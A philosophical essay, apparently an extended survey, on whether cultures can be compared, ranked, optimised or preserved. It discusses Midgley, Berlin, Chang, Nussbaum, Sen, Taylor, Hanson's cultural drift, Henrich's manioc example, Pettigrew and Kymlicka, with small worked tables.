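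Midgley rejects the isolationist view that we should say nothing about this. If we understand too little to blame the samurai, she argues, we also understand too little to praise them, and our respect for their culture is empty. Isolationism would also stop the samurai from criticising us. Midgley had read an anthropologist who called an Indigenous South American man's remarks about a Brazilian town, made after about two weeks there, a "damning indictment of Western civilization". If he could judge after two weeks, outsiders in general can judge, though they may need longer to do it well. If we couldn't judge other cultures, we would also lose much of our ability to judge our own, since we do this partly by comparing our ways with other people's.

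Midgley noticed that people who object to criticism of the samurai usually go on to defend them, perhaps by citing their discipline or suggesting that the passers-by accepted the custom. The appeal to consent relies on a modern Western standard that would have surprised a samurai. Midgley doesn't mention that Japan's own rulers outlawed the practice in the early 1600s, so some people in that culture evidently objected to it.

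Midgley's argument works well against isolationism and normative relativism. It is less effective against metaethical relativists, who can praise and blame the samurai as long as they add that their verdicts are true only by their own standards. Her best reply is that people rarely treat moral insights this way. Someone who comes to admire the samurai's discipline will think some form of it would be good in their own culture too.

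Wong's own theory, in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), combines relativism with limits. Wong holds that people develop moralities to promote cooperation and to bring some order to their own motives, and that only some moralities can do this, given what human beings are like. Because most people are fairly self-interested, for example, any adequate morality will include some form of reciprocity. But many moralities are adequate. Some traditions give priority to relationships and community, others to personal autonomy and rights, and Wong thinks neither kind is the one true morality.

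On this theory, a culture can be worse than another because its morality fails the test, but it may be impossible to rank two cultures that both pass. One worry is that a slave society may achieve a great deal of cooperation. Wong can answer that morality must also help individuals to flourish, but cultures also disagree about what flourishing is. An objectivist may also suspect that a better understanding of human nature would rule out more moralities than Wong expects.

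### Goods without a common measure

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin also thought that some conflicts between ways of life have no single right answer, but he rejected the label "relativism". He held that liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, are objective goods that can conflict and cannot be measured on a common scale. A judge who lets a remorseful thief go free, for example, gives up some justice for mercy. If Berlin was right, a culture that is strong in one good may have had to sacrifice another, and someone who prefers a different balance is not necessarily mistaken.

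Philosophers use "incommensurable" in more than one sense. Some mean that we can't say how much better one thing is than another. Others, including Joseph Raz, mean that neither thing is better and the two aren't equally good. Raz argued that this is possible, using the example of somebody choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of his reasoning, called the small-improvement argument, which applies to the careers as follows.

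1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, the small rise would have made the legal career better than the musical one.
5. The original careers are therefore not equally good, so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

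One objection is that one career may in fact be better, although we can't tell which. Suppose I can't tell which of two distant mountains is taller. If someone adds a stone to one of them, I still can't tell, but that doesn't show that neither is taller. Another objection is that "better" is vague, like "bald". It may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

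The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) instead argues in *The possibility of parity* that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different arts that calling them exactly equal in creativity would be strange. But we can still compare them. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, beginning with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ending with one plainly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor. A small difference in one respect can't make a comparison impossible where it was possible before, so by working back along the series we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too.

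Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, many small steps can lead from a comparable pair to an incomparable one. Chang had anticipated this worry and argued that "comparable" isn't vague. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her overall case as an argument by elimination, so the case is only as strong as her grounds for rejecting the other explanations, including ignorance.

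The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that two things are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. If two cultures are on a par, someone from a close-knit village and someone from a city where people value independence could each reasonably prefer home, without having to claim that the two cultures are exactly equal in value.

### Three cultures and two goods

Three hypothetical cultures each have scores from 0 to 10 for personal freedom and for how well people look after one another. Each culture has three totals, one for each set of weights, and each set lists the weight on freedom first.

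| Culture | Freedom | Care | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Culture C has more of both goods than A, so it ranks above A whatever the weights. The order of B and C depends on the weights, with C first at 0.8 and 0.2 and B first at 0.2 and 0.8. The result is a partial ranking, in which only some pairs have an order that holds for any weights.

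Rough agreement about weights can extend the ranking. C ranks above B whenever freedom has a weight above 0.375, so people who give freedom a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 will all put C ahead of B, though they may disagree about A and B. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that such partial rankings are often enough for practical decisions, and that it is a mistake to wait for complete ones.

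The table also shows why it matters whether A and B are equal or unranked. C scores one point more than A on each good. If equal weights are correct, A and B tie, so C is better than B. If no set of weights is correct, A and B are unranked, and C may be better than A without being better than B.

All this assumes that somebody can produce the scores, which is part of what Berlin disputed. To give B a 7 for care, a judge has to decide how nursing one's parents compares with helping strangers, and how to score a culture that is kind to sons and harsh to daughters-in-law. The result also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose another judge agrees that B is the most caring culture but gives it 5 instead of 7. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B's total falls to 4.6 and C comes first with 4.8, even though both judges rank the cultures in the same order on each good.

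The judgment that C is better than A doesn't depend on such details, because it requires only that C has more of each good. Few pairs of cultures are likely to be this simple to compare. If there were ten independent goods and each culture were equally likely to lead on each of them, one of the two would lead on all ten only about once in 512 cases. Clear cases should be somewhat more common than that, because real goods are connected. Wealth, for instance, helps to provide several of them.

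### Standards for comparing lives

In 1993 the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum tried to find a standard for comparing cultures in experiences that all human beings share. Everyone feels fear and bodily appetites, and every society has to distribute resources. Following Aristotle, she asked what it means to handle each of these well, and described the answer as a virtue, such as courage for fear or moderation for appetites. On this view, two cultures that disagree about courage are giving rival answers to the same question, and one answer may be better. Nussbaum accepted that there is sometimes more than one correct answer, and that the details may depend on local practices. Sceptics reply that people have responded to bodily appetites with everything from asceticism to hedonism, and that it is not obvious from human nature how far to indulge them.

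The capability approach, which Sen began and Nussbaum developed in her own way, partly avoids this objection by focusing on what people are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. A monastery can therefore do well by this standard if the monks can leave. Sen and Nussbaum also distrust measures of satisfaction because people can learn to want only what they are likely to get, so a woman who was never allowed to learn to read may truthfully say that she doesn't miss it.

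Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, friendship and play, and thinks every society should bring everyone up to a threshold on each. Sen has refused to fix a list and would leave both the list and the weights to public discussion. Nussbaum's thresholds allow clearer judgments, at least about failures, because one can say that a society fails people who lack basic health care without ranking all the societies that provide it. Sen's approach is easier to adapt, but if powerful people dominate the discussion, they may leave out the capabilities that others lack.

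The anthropologist Robert Edgerton wrote *Sick Societies* (1992) to refute the belief that all societies are equally successful. He thought a society was failing if its own beliefs or institutions caused it to die out, left so many members dissatisfied that it might not last, or damaged people's health so badly that they couldn't meet their needs. Like Nussbaum's thresholds, these tests pick out bad cases without ranking the rest, and Brown reports that Edgerton was reluctant to produce a ranking.

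Survival is the weakest of these tests. Williams pointed out that people can usually survive a change in their society's values, even one that someone counts as the end of the society. He remarked that some Welsh nationalists gave the impression that forgetting Welsh would literally kill people. A cruel society may also last for centuries while a gentle one falls to an invader.

Dissatisfaction among members is better evidence, and it suggests a standard from inside the culture. In the imaginary town where 55 of 100 brides would rather have chosen their own husbands, a critic can appeal to the brides' wishes, and perhaps to the town's belief that parents should make their daughters happy. But the people with most to complain about may be afraid to speak or may have learned not to expect better, and a culture can be cruel while fully following its own principles.

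Criticism from inside a culture can also lead to a comparison with another. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre has argued that people can sometimes imagine themselves inside a rival tradition and discover that it is rationally superior to their own. They may find that it solves a problem their own tradition recognises but can't solve. This is a fairly strong reason to think the other tradition better in that respect, because they are judging it by their own standards.

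### Whether every standard is just another culture's

Herskovits would have suspected that all these standards are Western values presented as universal. Sen's emphasis on what each individual can choose suits some cultures better than others, even though he was born in India. A community that thinks daughters should not be able to leave a marriage will score badly on capabilities, and its elders may say that the standard was rigged against them.

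In a sense they would be right. A useful standard must be one that some culture could fail, and it will conflict with the values of any culture that does. But the elders' view that families should decide is also cultural, as is the belief that outsiders should respect it. If coming from a culture disqualified a standard, it would disqualify these beliefs too, and the elders would have no grounds for complaint. Someone has to examine the reasons for each standard, wherever it came from. Midgley adds that Western culture is itself a mixture of Greek, Jewish, Norse and many other influences, so calling an idea "Western" does little to establish who can use it.

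The history of the Universal Declaration gives some support to both sides. Delegates from China, Lebanon and India helped to write it, and Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in its first article. It passed in December 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. But most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

A standard built on widely shared values, such as family loyalty and reciprocity, would be foreign to almost nobody but too broad to decide much. Brown makes this criticism of the principle that nobody should take a life without justification, which is true enough but does not specify what counts as a justification.

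Brown prefers an approach he takes from Seyla Benhabib, in which people from different cultures work out common principles in a democratic conversation. He admits that this leaves much unsettled. The approach also assumes that everyone affected should have an equal say, which many elders would dispute. Every proposal seems to need at least one moral premise that some culture rejects, and its defenders can only argue for that premise.

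### Practices, institutions and whole cultures

People are often quick to condemn a culture for something that happens in it. In the imaginary town, a father locks up his daughter until she accepts a suitor, and we can judge that practice by what it does to her. The institution of arranged marriage might continue without the practice, with parents making suggestions and daughters free to refuse, so judging the institution means looking at the forms it could take and what would replace it. The town's culture also includes its songs, cooking, manners towards strangers and way of settling quarrels, and we learn almost nothing about these from how the father treats his daughter.

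Even a practice can be hard to judge fairly. Brown calls it deplorable that some communities kill people accused of sorcery, and he doubts that many anthropologists would object if a government suppressed the killings carefully and evenhandedly. But where there are no police, and people believe that a sorcerer has murdered a relative and will attack again, the killers think they are defending their families. They are terribly mistaken about the facts, but it doesn't follow that they care less about innocent life than people elsewhere do.

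Institutions are usually easier to compare when they have the same purpose. One could compare how often courts in two countries convict innocent people, or how often brides in two towns regret their marriages. An institution that does better at one task may still do worse at others.

To rank whole cultures, we would have to list every relevant practice and institution, give each a weight, decide whose lives to count, and choose a date. The anthropologist Elvin Hatch was willing to judge institutions by whether they promote human well-being, and treated fairness and freedom from physical coercion as signs of it. But he thought that "summary calculations of overall moral standing are nearly meaningless". This seems right for most pairs of cultures, but there are extreme cases. Uncertainty about weights is not a good reason to refuse to say that Nazi Germany was worse than Denmark in 1940. Even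 then, we are mostly judging what a government and its supporters did over a few years, and German culture included people who opposed them.

### Taylor's presumption of equal worth

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought we should presume that all cultures have equal worth before we know much about them, because cultures matter so much to who people become. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* explains, he argued that people form their identities in dialogue with others, and can suffer real damage if those around them show contempt for their group.

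In his 1992 essay on recognition, Taylor restricted this presumption to cultures that have shaped whole societies over a long time, not every passing phase or subculture. He thought a way of life that has given meaning to large numbers of very different people almost certainly contains something that deserves admiration. He also meant the presumption as a starting point for study, which might prove it wrong. He thought, and Midgley would have agreed, that demanding a favourable verdict in advance was pointless, because praise given on demand is condescending.

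Brian Barry, a British political theorist, objected that nobody can consistently affirm every culture's beliefs about what is true and right, because those beliefs contradict one another. This is a good objection to declaring all cultures equally correct, but Taylor could reply that a culture may be mistaken about many things and still have great worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Culture* similarly argues that we can take the value of culture seriously without defending every practice.

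Jürgen Habermas objected on different grounds, arguing that people are entitled to equal respect whether or not their culture has achieved anything excellent. If a minority's rights depended on the merit of its literature, it could lose them if critics judged that literature poor. Susan Wolf likewise argued that a school should teach the stories of its pupils' various communities because those children belong to the country, and need not compare the stories' quality first. Both objections suggest that equal citizenship is a better basis for recognising minority cultures than the judgment of worth Taylor relied on.

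Taylor also didn't need a word as strong as "equal". If Japan and France had been exactly equal in worth in 1600, Japan would have become the better culture when its rulers banned the testing of swords on passers-by, unless France had improved by exactly as much. It makes more sense to say that the two were on a par, or could not be compared, and that the ban made Japan better than it had been.

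## What it would mean to optimise a culture

To optimise something is to pick the best available alternative by some measure and bring it about. Anyone who wants to optimise a culture needs a measure for scoring ways of life, a set of ways of life that its members could adopt, and a means of getting from the present one to a better one.

Even with an agreed objective, the other two can be hard to find. Many customs work only if nearly everyone follows them. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, everybody had to change sides on the same morning. A government can organise that for traffic, but it can't set a date for people to start trusting strangers. Customs also depend on one another. The imaginary town where parents choose most of the husbands may rely on those marriages to settle quarrels between families, so letting daughters choose could also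 make those quarrels harder to settle.

### Four objectives and one policy

In a hypothetical country, women have 1.5 children on average. The government bans contraception and taxes childless adults, and the average rises to 2.5. A population without migration stays level at about 2.1 children per woman. After three generations, births per generation would therefore be about 36 per cent of today's number without the policy and 169 per cent with it.

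| Objective | What it counts | Likely verdict on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and spread | How many people carry the culture on, and for how long | For |
| Members' welfare | How well members' lives go | Against at first, perhaps for it later, when more workers support the old |
| The culture's present values | What members now think important | Against, if they care more about choosing for themselves than about large families |
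| An outside moral standard | For example, Nussbaum's central capabilities, which include choice about having children | Against, whatever members think |

Anyone optimising for survival has to decide what must survive, even though survival looks like the most objective of the four. Patten holds that a culture continues if its members bring up the next generation, even if that generation drops every value it was taught. A priest who wants the faith to last would count believers instead. Welfare raises the question of whether to count people who would not otherwise exist. The extra children are a large gain if one adds up everyone's welfare and their lives are good, but if one takes the average, they matter only if they raise or lower it.

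A policy can also fail to achieve its own objective. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and births nearly doubled the next year. The birth rate then fell back as people found ways around the ban, and many women died from illegal abortions.

The objectives don't always conflict. If the government paid parents generously instead of banning contraception, the policy might satisfy all four.

### Selection between groups

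Cultures can become better at surviving without anybody planning it. This requires that groups differ in their customs and pass them on to new members, and that the customs affect which groups grow, shrink or attract imitators. A custom is adaptive in this sense if it helps the people or group that have it to last and spread.

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) gives the example of two herding peoples. One forbids stealing from anyone who follows the same rule, while the other protects only relatives from theft. Members of the second people will lose more animals to one another. Over time they may have fewer surviving children, join the first people, or copy its rule. A herder can't start the better rule alone, because his neighbours would keep taking his cattle while he spared theirs.

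Genetic differences between neighbouring groups fade when people move and marry across the border. Cultural differences last longer because newcomers often adopt local customs. Selection between groups can therefore act on more cultural variation than genetic variation.

Handley and Mathew looked for traces of such selection among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who herd animals in northern Kenya, compete for water and pasture, and sometimes raid each other. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 norms, and used the cultural fixation index to calculate what share of the variation lay between groups. The share was 0.2 to 5.8 per cent when they compared clans or territorial sections of the same people, and 8.7 to 21.5 per cent when they compared the four peoples.

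Participants also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Depending on the participant, the stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan or another people. When the cultural distance to the stranger's group rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would favour cooperation fell by nearly half.

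This result is less precise than it sounds because, with one exception, the analysis used the same average distance whenever the stranger came from another people. It is therefore close to a finding that people feel less obliged to help members of other ethnic groups, which many theories would predict. Cultural distance also correlated so closely with geographical distance (0.93) that the two are hard to separate, though geography had no significant effect of its own in the analysis.

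Where people stop cooperating is more informative. Turkana norms deter a man from raiding nearly a million other Turkana, most of whom he will never meet, yet encourage him to raid neighbouring peoples, even though he might benefit from sharing pasture with them. Neither familiarity nor self-interest explains this well, but competition between peoples might. The Rendille were the one exception in the analysis, favouring help for Samburu strangers over help for Rendille from another clan. The Rendille are few and need to stay on good terms with the stronger Samburu, and Handley and Mathew suspect that elders deliberately shaped this norm.

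Selection between groups is also slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' reports from New Guinea to estimate how often local groups disappeared. The rates ranged from about 2 to 31 per cent per generation, and they concluded that a custom that benefits groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Suppose one group in ten has a useful custom, and in every generation a tenth of the groups without it disappear and are replaced by offshoots of the surviving groups. Nine groups in ten will have the custom after about 42 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. Imitation can be much faster if people can see which of their neighbours' customs are worth copying.

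The philosopher Tim Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, sets aside selection between groups but doubts that selection of any kind is needed to explain every useful custom. He notes that Darwin used the idea sparingly. Darwin thought that tribes with loyal and courageous members would defeat others, but he explained later improvements in morality by language, experience and reasoning. By "improvement" he meant that people's rules came closer to the golden rule, not that they helped anyone to win.

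Whether a custom spreads is a separate question from whether it is good, and adaptive customs can be terrible. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men, and the norms behind them may persist because successful raiders gain animals and land. *The Past And Future Of Good And Evil*, an essay by the American economist Robin Hanson, argues that the strongest selection has usually come from activities people consider evil, such as war in the farming era. That may underrate gentler kinds of success, since groups also grow when outsiders like their way of life and join.

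### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson has argued since 2024 that selection no longer keeps the world's main cultures adaptive. *My Culture Posts*, his list of his writings, lists "Beware Cultural Drift", an essay from April of that year, first. He explained his reasoning to the interviewer Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

1. Some features of a culture, such as its laws and basic morals, have to be much the same for everyone in it. People can't each try out their own version, so selection works on these features only when some whole cultures do better than others.
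2. This requires many cultures. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Nation-building merged them into one or two hundred national ones, and elites everywhere now share much the same outlook.
3. It also requires that cultures suffer for their mistakes. War, famine and disease once finished off villages with harmful customs, but rich and peaceful nations hardly ever die.
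4. Circumstances change faster. The world economy used to double in about a thousand years and now takes about twenty.
5. Values change faster too, because people admire activists who overturn them, whether or not the new values are adaptive.
6. Shared values will therefore wander away from whatever would keep a culture going.

Hanson came to this argument through falling birth rates, which he still considers the clearest symptom. He noticed that about half a dozen cultural trends were all lowering fertility, and wondered why so many had the same effect. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (October 2026), he says that world births peaked in 2016, that population will start to fall in about thirty years, and that innovation will then slow to a stop. He expects insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which double in number every twenty years, to replace the present world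 civilisation unless it changes course.

The first step is convincing for laws and for norms that work only when everyone shares them. The second is more doubtful. Countries' answers to the World Values Survey have mostly moved apart since 1981, which one would not expect if cultures were merging. Hanson could answer that elites have converged even if publics haven't, and that today's differences are small compared with those between peasant villages in 1700. The comparison with 1700 is hard to check because there are no surveys of values from that time.

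Falling fertility is also weaker evidence than it seems. Birth rates have dropped in countries with different attitudes to religion, obedience and the role of women. A shared modern culture may be responsible, but cheap contraception and the cost of raising children could have the same effect in very different cultures. Projecting the growth of the Amish over several centuries assumes that their children will keep having large families and staying in the community once the Amish number in the hundreds of millions.

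### Steering by markets

In *The End Of Culture*, Hanson proposes that people steer cultures deliberately instead of leaving them to blind selection, and he doesn't want to bring back famine and war. He thinks this would require people to learn how to manage cultures, build governments that can achieve the goals they are given, and come to value adaptation more.

Hanson's main tool is the prediction market, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. A small community might set up a market in its own future success, measured by an agreed test. If traders expected a new school policy to drive young families away, they would sell and the price would fall, so the community would learn of the mistake before it proved fatal. The community would reward its leaders when the price rose and dismiss them when it fell. For large groups, he suggests betting on the date of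 an achievement that a collapse of civilisation would delay, such as a million people living in space. A third option is to let profit-seeking firms run most areas of life, including government. He thinks AI might also end the problem, since competing firms run most of the AI world and AIs may replace people in the economy.

The markets would be only as good as the test. If it counted descendants, leaders could raise the price with policies like the contraception ban. If it counted people who still held the community's values, leaders would have a reason to stop members from changing their minds. Settling space is also only loosely linked to avoiding collapse, because a government could spend heavily on rockets while families and schools decayed.

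In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, from 26 October 2026, Hanson compares himself with four earlier writers who wanted to guide cultural evolution deliberately, among them the psychologist B. F. Skinner. He thinks they had no mechanism to stop leaders from serving themselves while pretending to manage the culture, and regards his proposals for one as perhaps his most unusual contribution. A later post, *Cultural Scope*, suggests reducing how much of people's behaviour their culture fixes, a partial remedy that would require less of governments. If fewer things have to be the same for everybody, there is less to drift. He admits that nobody understands very well how to do this.

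### Maladaptive by whose standard

Critics have objected that "maladaptive" has no clear sense when applied to values. A bird's wing is maladaptive if it leaves the bird with fewer offspring, but people don't hold values mainly to have offspring. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection between cultures is working as it should. The losses Hanson fears, such as the loss of liberal values and innovation, are losses by the standards of his own culture. The post concludes that he could simply say his culture is shrinking and that this is bad.

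Hanson answers in *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias* that adaptation need not be anyone's only value, but that no value lasts long unless it belongs to a fairly adaptive package. He compares this to having an hour to pack one suitcase before an invasion, when what one packs matters, but less than leaving in time.

This gives "maladaptive" a clear enough meaning, and it makes survival a condition for achieving other objectives instead of the objective itself. But many different cultures could meet that condition, so it doesn't help to choose among them. Values can also spread beyond the descendants of those who first held them, as Christianity did, so a group with few children may still pass on its values.

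There is also a limit to which values an adaptive culture can include. Hanson lists democracy, gender equality and open inquiry among the things that may disappear, and says that people who want to keep them must mix them into an adaptive culture. If only cultures without gender equality could maintain their populations, caring about gender equality would give someone little reason to save such a culture. It might be better to enjoy a good way of life for two more centuries than to replace it now with one that lasts.

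### Customs that work for unknown reasons

People who design a culture on purpose may throw out something useful because they don't know what it does. Joseph Henrich made manioc preparation the standard example. The Tukanoan people of northwest Amazonia live largely on bitter manioc, a root containing chemicals that release cyanide. Women peel and grate the roots, wash the mash, and strain it to separate the fibre from the starch and liquid. They boil the liquid at once to make a drink, but store the starch and fibre, ideally for two days, before baking them into a bread called casabe.

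Experiments measured how much of the root's original poison remained in the bread.

| Time in storage | Share of the poison left |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| One day | 7.4% |
| Two days | 3.2% |

Henrich points out that the bitter taste is gone before storage begins, and that slow cyanide poisoning takes years to make people ill. A sensible cook would see no reason to wait, and even one who measured the poison after a day would conclude that storage hardly helps. The women told the anthropologist Darna Dufour that they did it as their mothers had. Henrich argues that people who faithfully copied their elders gained a protection that none of them understood.

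Lewens thinks this explanation is incomplete. If nobody could see any benefit in waiting, it is hard to explain why the first woman kept doing it and why others copied her. Neighbours might have copied healthier families, but they would have had to guess that the bread made those families healthier, rather than the way they walked or sang. Lewens suggests that people noticed the taste. Two days of fermentation give the bread an open texture and a sourdough flavour that Tukanoan people prize, and women know whose bread is good because they eat together. Some women may also have known more than Henrich supposes. One told Dufour that fresh mash could kill chickens, so she stored it before feeding it to them.

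If Lewens is right, people had a reason for the custom, but it wasn't the one that mattered most for their health. A reformer who asked them would have heard about flavour, and might have offered a quicker recipe with added yeast. This is a strong argument for testing a change on a small scale and for a long time before everyone adopts it. It is a weaker argument for trusting tradition, because other peoples who eat bitter manioc also follow inherited recipes, and some of them suffer serious illness because theirs remove less of the poison.

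People can sometimes work out a good rule in advance. *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms* (Cofnas, 2018) discusses an experiment in which players chose between a group that could punish free riders and one that couldn't. Most began in the group without punishment and moved only after cooperation there collapsed, which Henrich took as evidence that people can't foresee which institutions will work. Cofnas objects that the players weren't allowed to talk. In experiments that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues published in 1992, two groups discussed a similar problem before playing. They quickly agreed on a strategy and fines, and achieved about 95 per cent of the best possible result. But these players knew the payoffs and shared a goal, advantages that someone redesigning marriage or religion doesn't have.

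### When the standard changes too

Even if the designers understand every custom perfectly, when they change people's values they also change the standard by which people will judge the result. In the imaginary town, a reform ends arranged marriage, and within two generations people care less about family harmony and more about choosing for themselves. They used to give harmony a weight of 0.8 and choice a weight of 0.2, and now they give harmony 0.2 and choice 0.8.

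| Way of life | Harmony | Own choice | Score by old values | Score by new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| After the reform | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The grandparents expected the reform to make things worse, and by their values it did. Their grandchildren think it was a great success. By either generation's standard, the change was large. But if researchers asked people before and after the reform how good life in the town was, the average would rise only slightly, from 7.8 to 8.0, because the two groups would be judging by different standards.

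A reader of Hanson's *Abstraction Worsens Drift* remarks that most people in 1500 would have been horrified by women who vote and own land, and asks whether drift might therefore be good. Our approval of these changes doesn't show that they were improvements, since people tend to approve of whatever values they were brought up with. Better evidence would come from people who had lived under both arrangements, or from reasons that people in 1500 could have recognised, such as the benefits of owning land, which many women then might have seen.

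In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to make such choices. He writes about individuals, such as someone deciding whether to have a child when parenthood will change what they care about. He argues that, roughly, they should score each option by a weighted average of the values they have held, hold now, and would hold if they chose it. They may give their past, present and future values different weights.

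If the town gives equal weight to the values people hold before and after the choice, keeping arranged marriage scores 7.8, because people would go on holding the old values. The reform scores 6.5, the average of 5.0 and 8.0, so by this method the town should keep its custom. For the reform to win, the new values need more than 93 per cent of the weight. They would get it if the town counted the present generation and at least fifteen future ones equally, but then the people making the decision would hardly count. One could instead score both ways of life by both sets of values, even though nobody will ever hold the new values if the town keeps its custom. The reform then wins, with an average of 6.5 against 6.0 for the custom.

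A person's later values at least belong to the same person, but a culture's later values mostly belong to other people, so the proposal becomes Harsanyi's weighted sum spread over time, and the weights are just as hard to set. A government could also do well under the proposal by teaching people to be content with anything. If the town's schools raised children to score any way of life at 10, the future part of the average would be perfect however badly the town treated them. To exclude such a policy, the present generation would have to give those children's values little weight, and it could justify that only by appealing to its own current values.

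## Which parts of a culture to preserve and which to leave open to change

Nobody could preserve everything in a culture, and few people would want to. The philosopher Constantine Sandis gives the examples of fox-hunting and the topless models on page three of The Sun, a British newspaper. Both have been part of British culture, but that doesn't make them worth keeping.

"Preserving a culture" can mean keeping a group in existence as a distinct group or keeping the practices its members now consider central, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Culture* explains. During the Quiet Revolution, French-speaking Quebecers remained a distinct group while dropping many of the practices they had considered central. People who argue for preservation often have only one of these meanings in mind.

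### A context for choice

Will Kymlicka's argument starts from individual freedom. He thinks people can choose how to live only if they have meaningful options, and that their culture provides these options. The majority's culture gets state support by default, because a state has to run its schools and courts in some language and usually picks the majority's. Nobody chooses to be born into a minority, so Kymlicka compares the disadvantage to being born poor, and thinks the majority should help correct it.

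Will Kymlicka argues for protecting a group's language and institutions more than any particular custom. He supports "external protections", which shield a minority from the economic and political power of outsiders. He rejects "internal restrictions", which let a group limit its own members' freedom.

Jeremy Waldron objected in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that people don't need a culture of their own. Americans draw on the Bible, Roman myths and the Grimms' fairy tales, which never belonged to a single culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* quotes his remark that immersing oneself in an aboriginal people's traditions today would be an "artificial dislocation" from what is going on in the world. Kymlicka replied that borrowed options mean something to us only once they enter our own language and practices, as when American children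 learn the story of Cinderella in English.

That is a good reason to give people schools and courts in a language they speak, but a weaker reason to keep any particular language forever. Misael's children may have plenty of options in Spanish. Kymlicka can answer that people's self-respect depends on their own culture, so we shouldn't expect them to give it up. That answer applies to Misael, but less to grandchildren who never spoke Machiguenga.

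### Survival as a goal

Charles Taylor thought of French in Quebec as a good that people can only have together, and thought they may legitimately want their descendants to have it too. Quebec's language laws send most children to French-language schools. Taylor said approvingly that such policies "actively seek to create members of the community".

Kwame Anthony Appiah objected that, while parents can't help shaping their children, a state that wants there to be French speakers in a hundred years is making plans for people who haven't agreed to them and might prefer something else. One reply is that every school has to teach in some language, and children can't choose it in advance. But a state can avoid making it hard for them to leave later, and a young Quebecer who finishes a French-language school can still learn English and move to Toronto.

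Appiah's objection is more serious for the American Amish. In the 1970s some Amish communities won the right to take their children out of school at 14, having argued that children who had to stay until 16 were more likely to leave the community. The group's survival partly depends on its children not learning what they would need to live elsewhere. Some governments and charities offer shelter and schooling to people who leave strict religious communities, but a person who has never learned much about the outside world may not think to ask for help.

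### Attachment to what already exists

Near the end of his life, the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a lifelong socialist, defended a kind of conservatism. He argued that people who value a thing have a reason to keep that particular thing, as well as a reason to want as much value in the world as possible. Suppose a village dance has a value of 7 and a new festival that would displace it has a value of 8. Someone who wanted only the highest total would accept the festival, but Cohen would keep the dance unless the gain were large enough. He applied this only to things that are valuable in themselves, and did not think injustice was worth conserving.

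Cohen's view explains why people mourn a dialect even when their children speak another language well. It is harder to identify the existing thing that should be preserved. Samuel Scheffler argued in 2007 that cultures survive by changing, so nobody can have a general right to keep theirs as it is. English, for example, could not have stayed as it was in Chaucer's time and still had words for later inventions such as trains. Keeping a dialect alive also requires children to spend part of their childhood learning it, while preserving a painting does not. Cohen's view therefore seems to give people who love a custom a better reason to keep it up themselves than to make others do so.

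In *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, Jeffers (2015) defends people who keep up a custom for their culture's sake. He thinks this is permissible and even praiseworthy, and answers Waldron's and Scheffler's charges that such an aim is inauthentic or incoherent. The charge of inauthenticity has some force, since the ancestors who prayed for rain presumably wanted rain rather than to preserve the prayer. But someone may learn a song because her grandmother sang it and later love it for its tune.

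### Languages and the comparison with species

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, declared in 2001 that humanity needs cultural diversity as much as nature needs biodiversity. On this view, everyone loses when a culture disappears, because it may have held knowledge or ways of living that nobody else had.

Languages are the usual example, since people can count them. Ethnologue listed about 7,160 living languages in 2025 and classed nearly 3,200 of them, or 45 per cent, as endangered. Lindell Bromham and colleagues, who studied 6,511 languages in 2022, put the share at 37 per cent. The figures differ partly because researchers use different cut-offs between safe languages and those that children are ceasing to learn. Bromham and colleagues predicted that without intervention the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, and that 1,500 languages might no longer be spoken by the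 end of the century. Languages were more often endangered where there were more roads, and where people spent more years in school. Schools may cause some of the loss by teaching only in a dominant language, but the study can't establish that.

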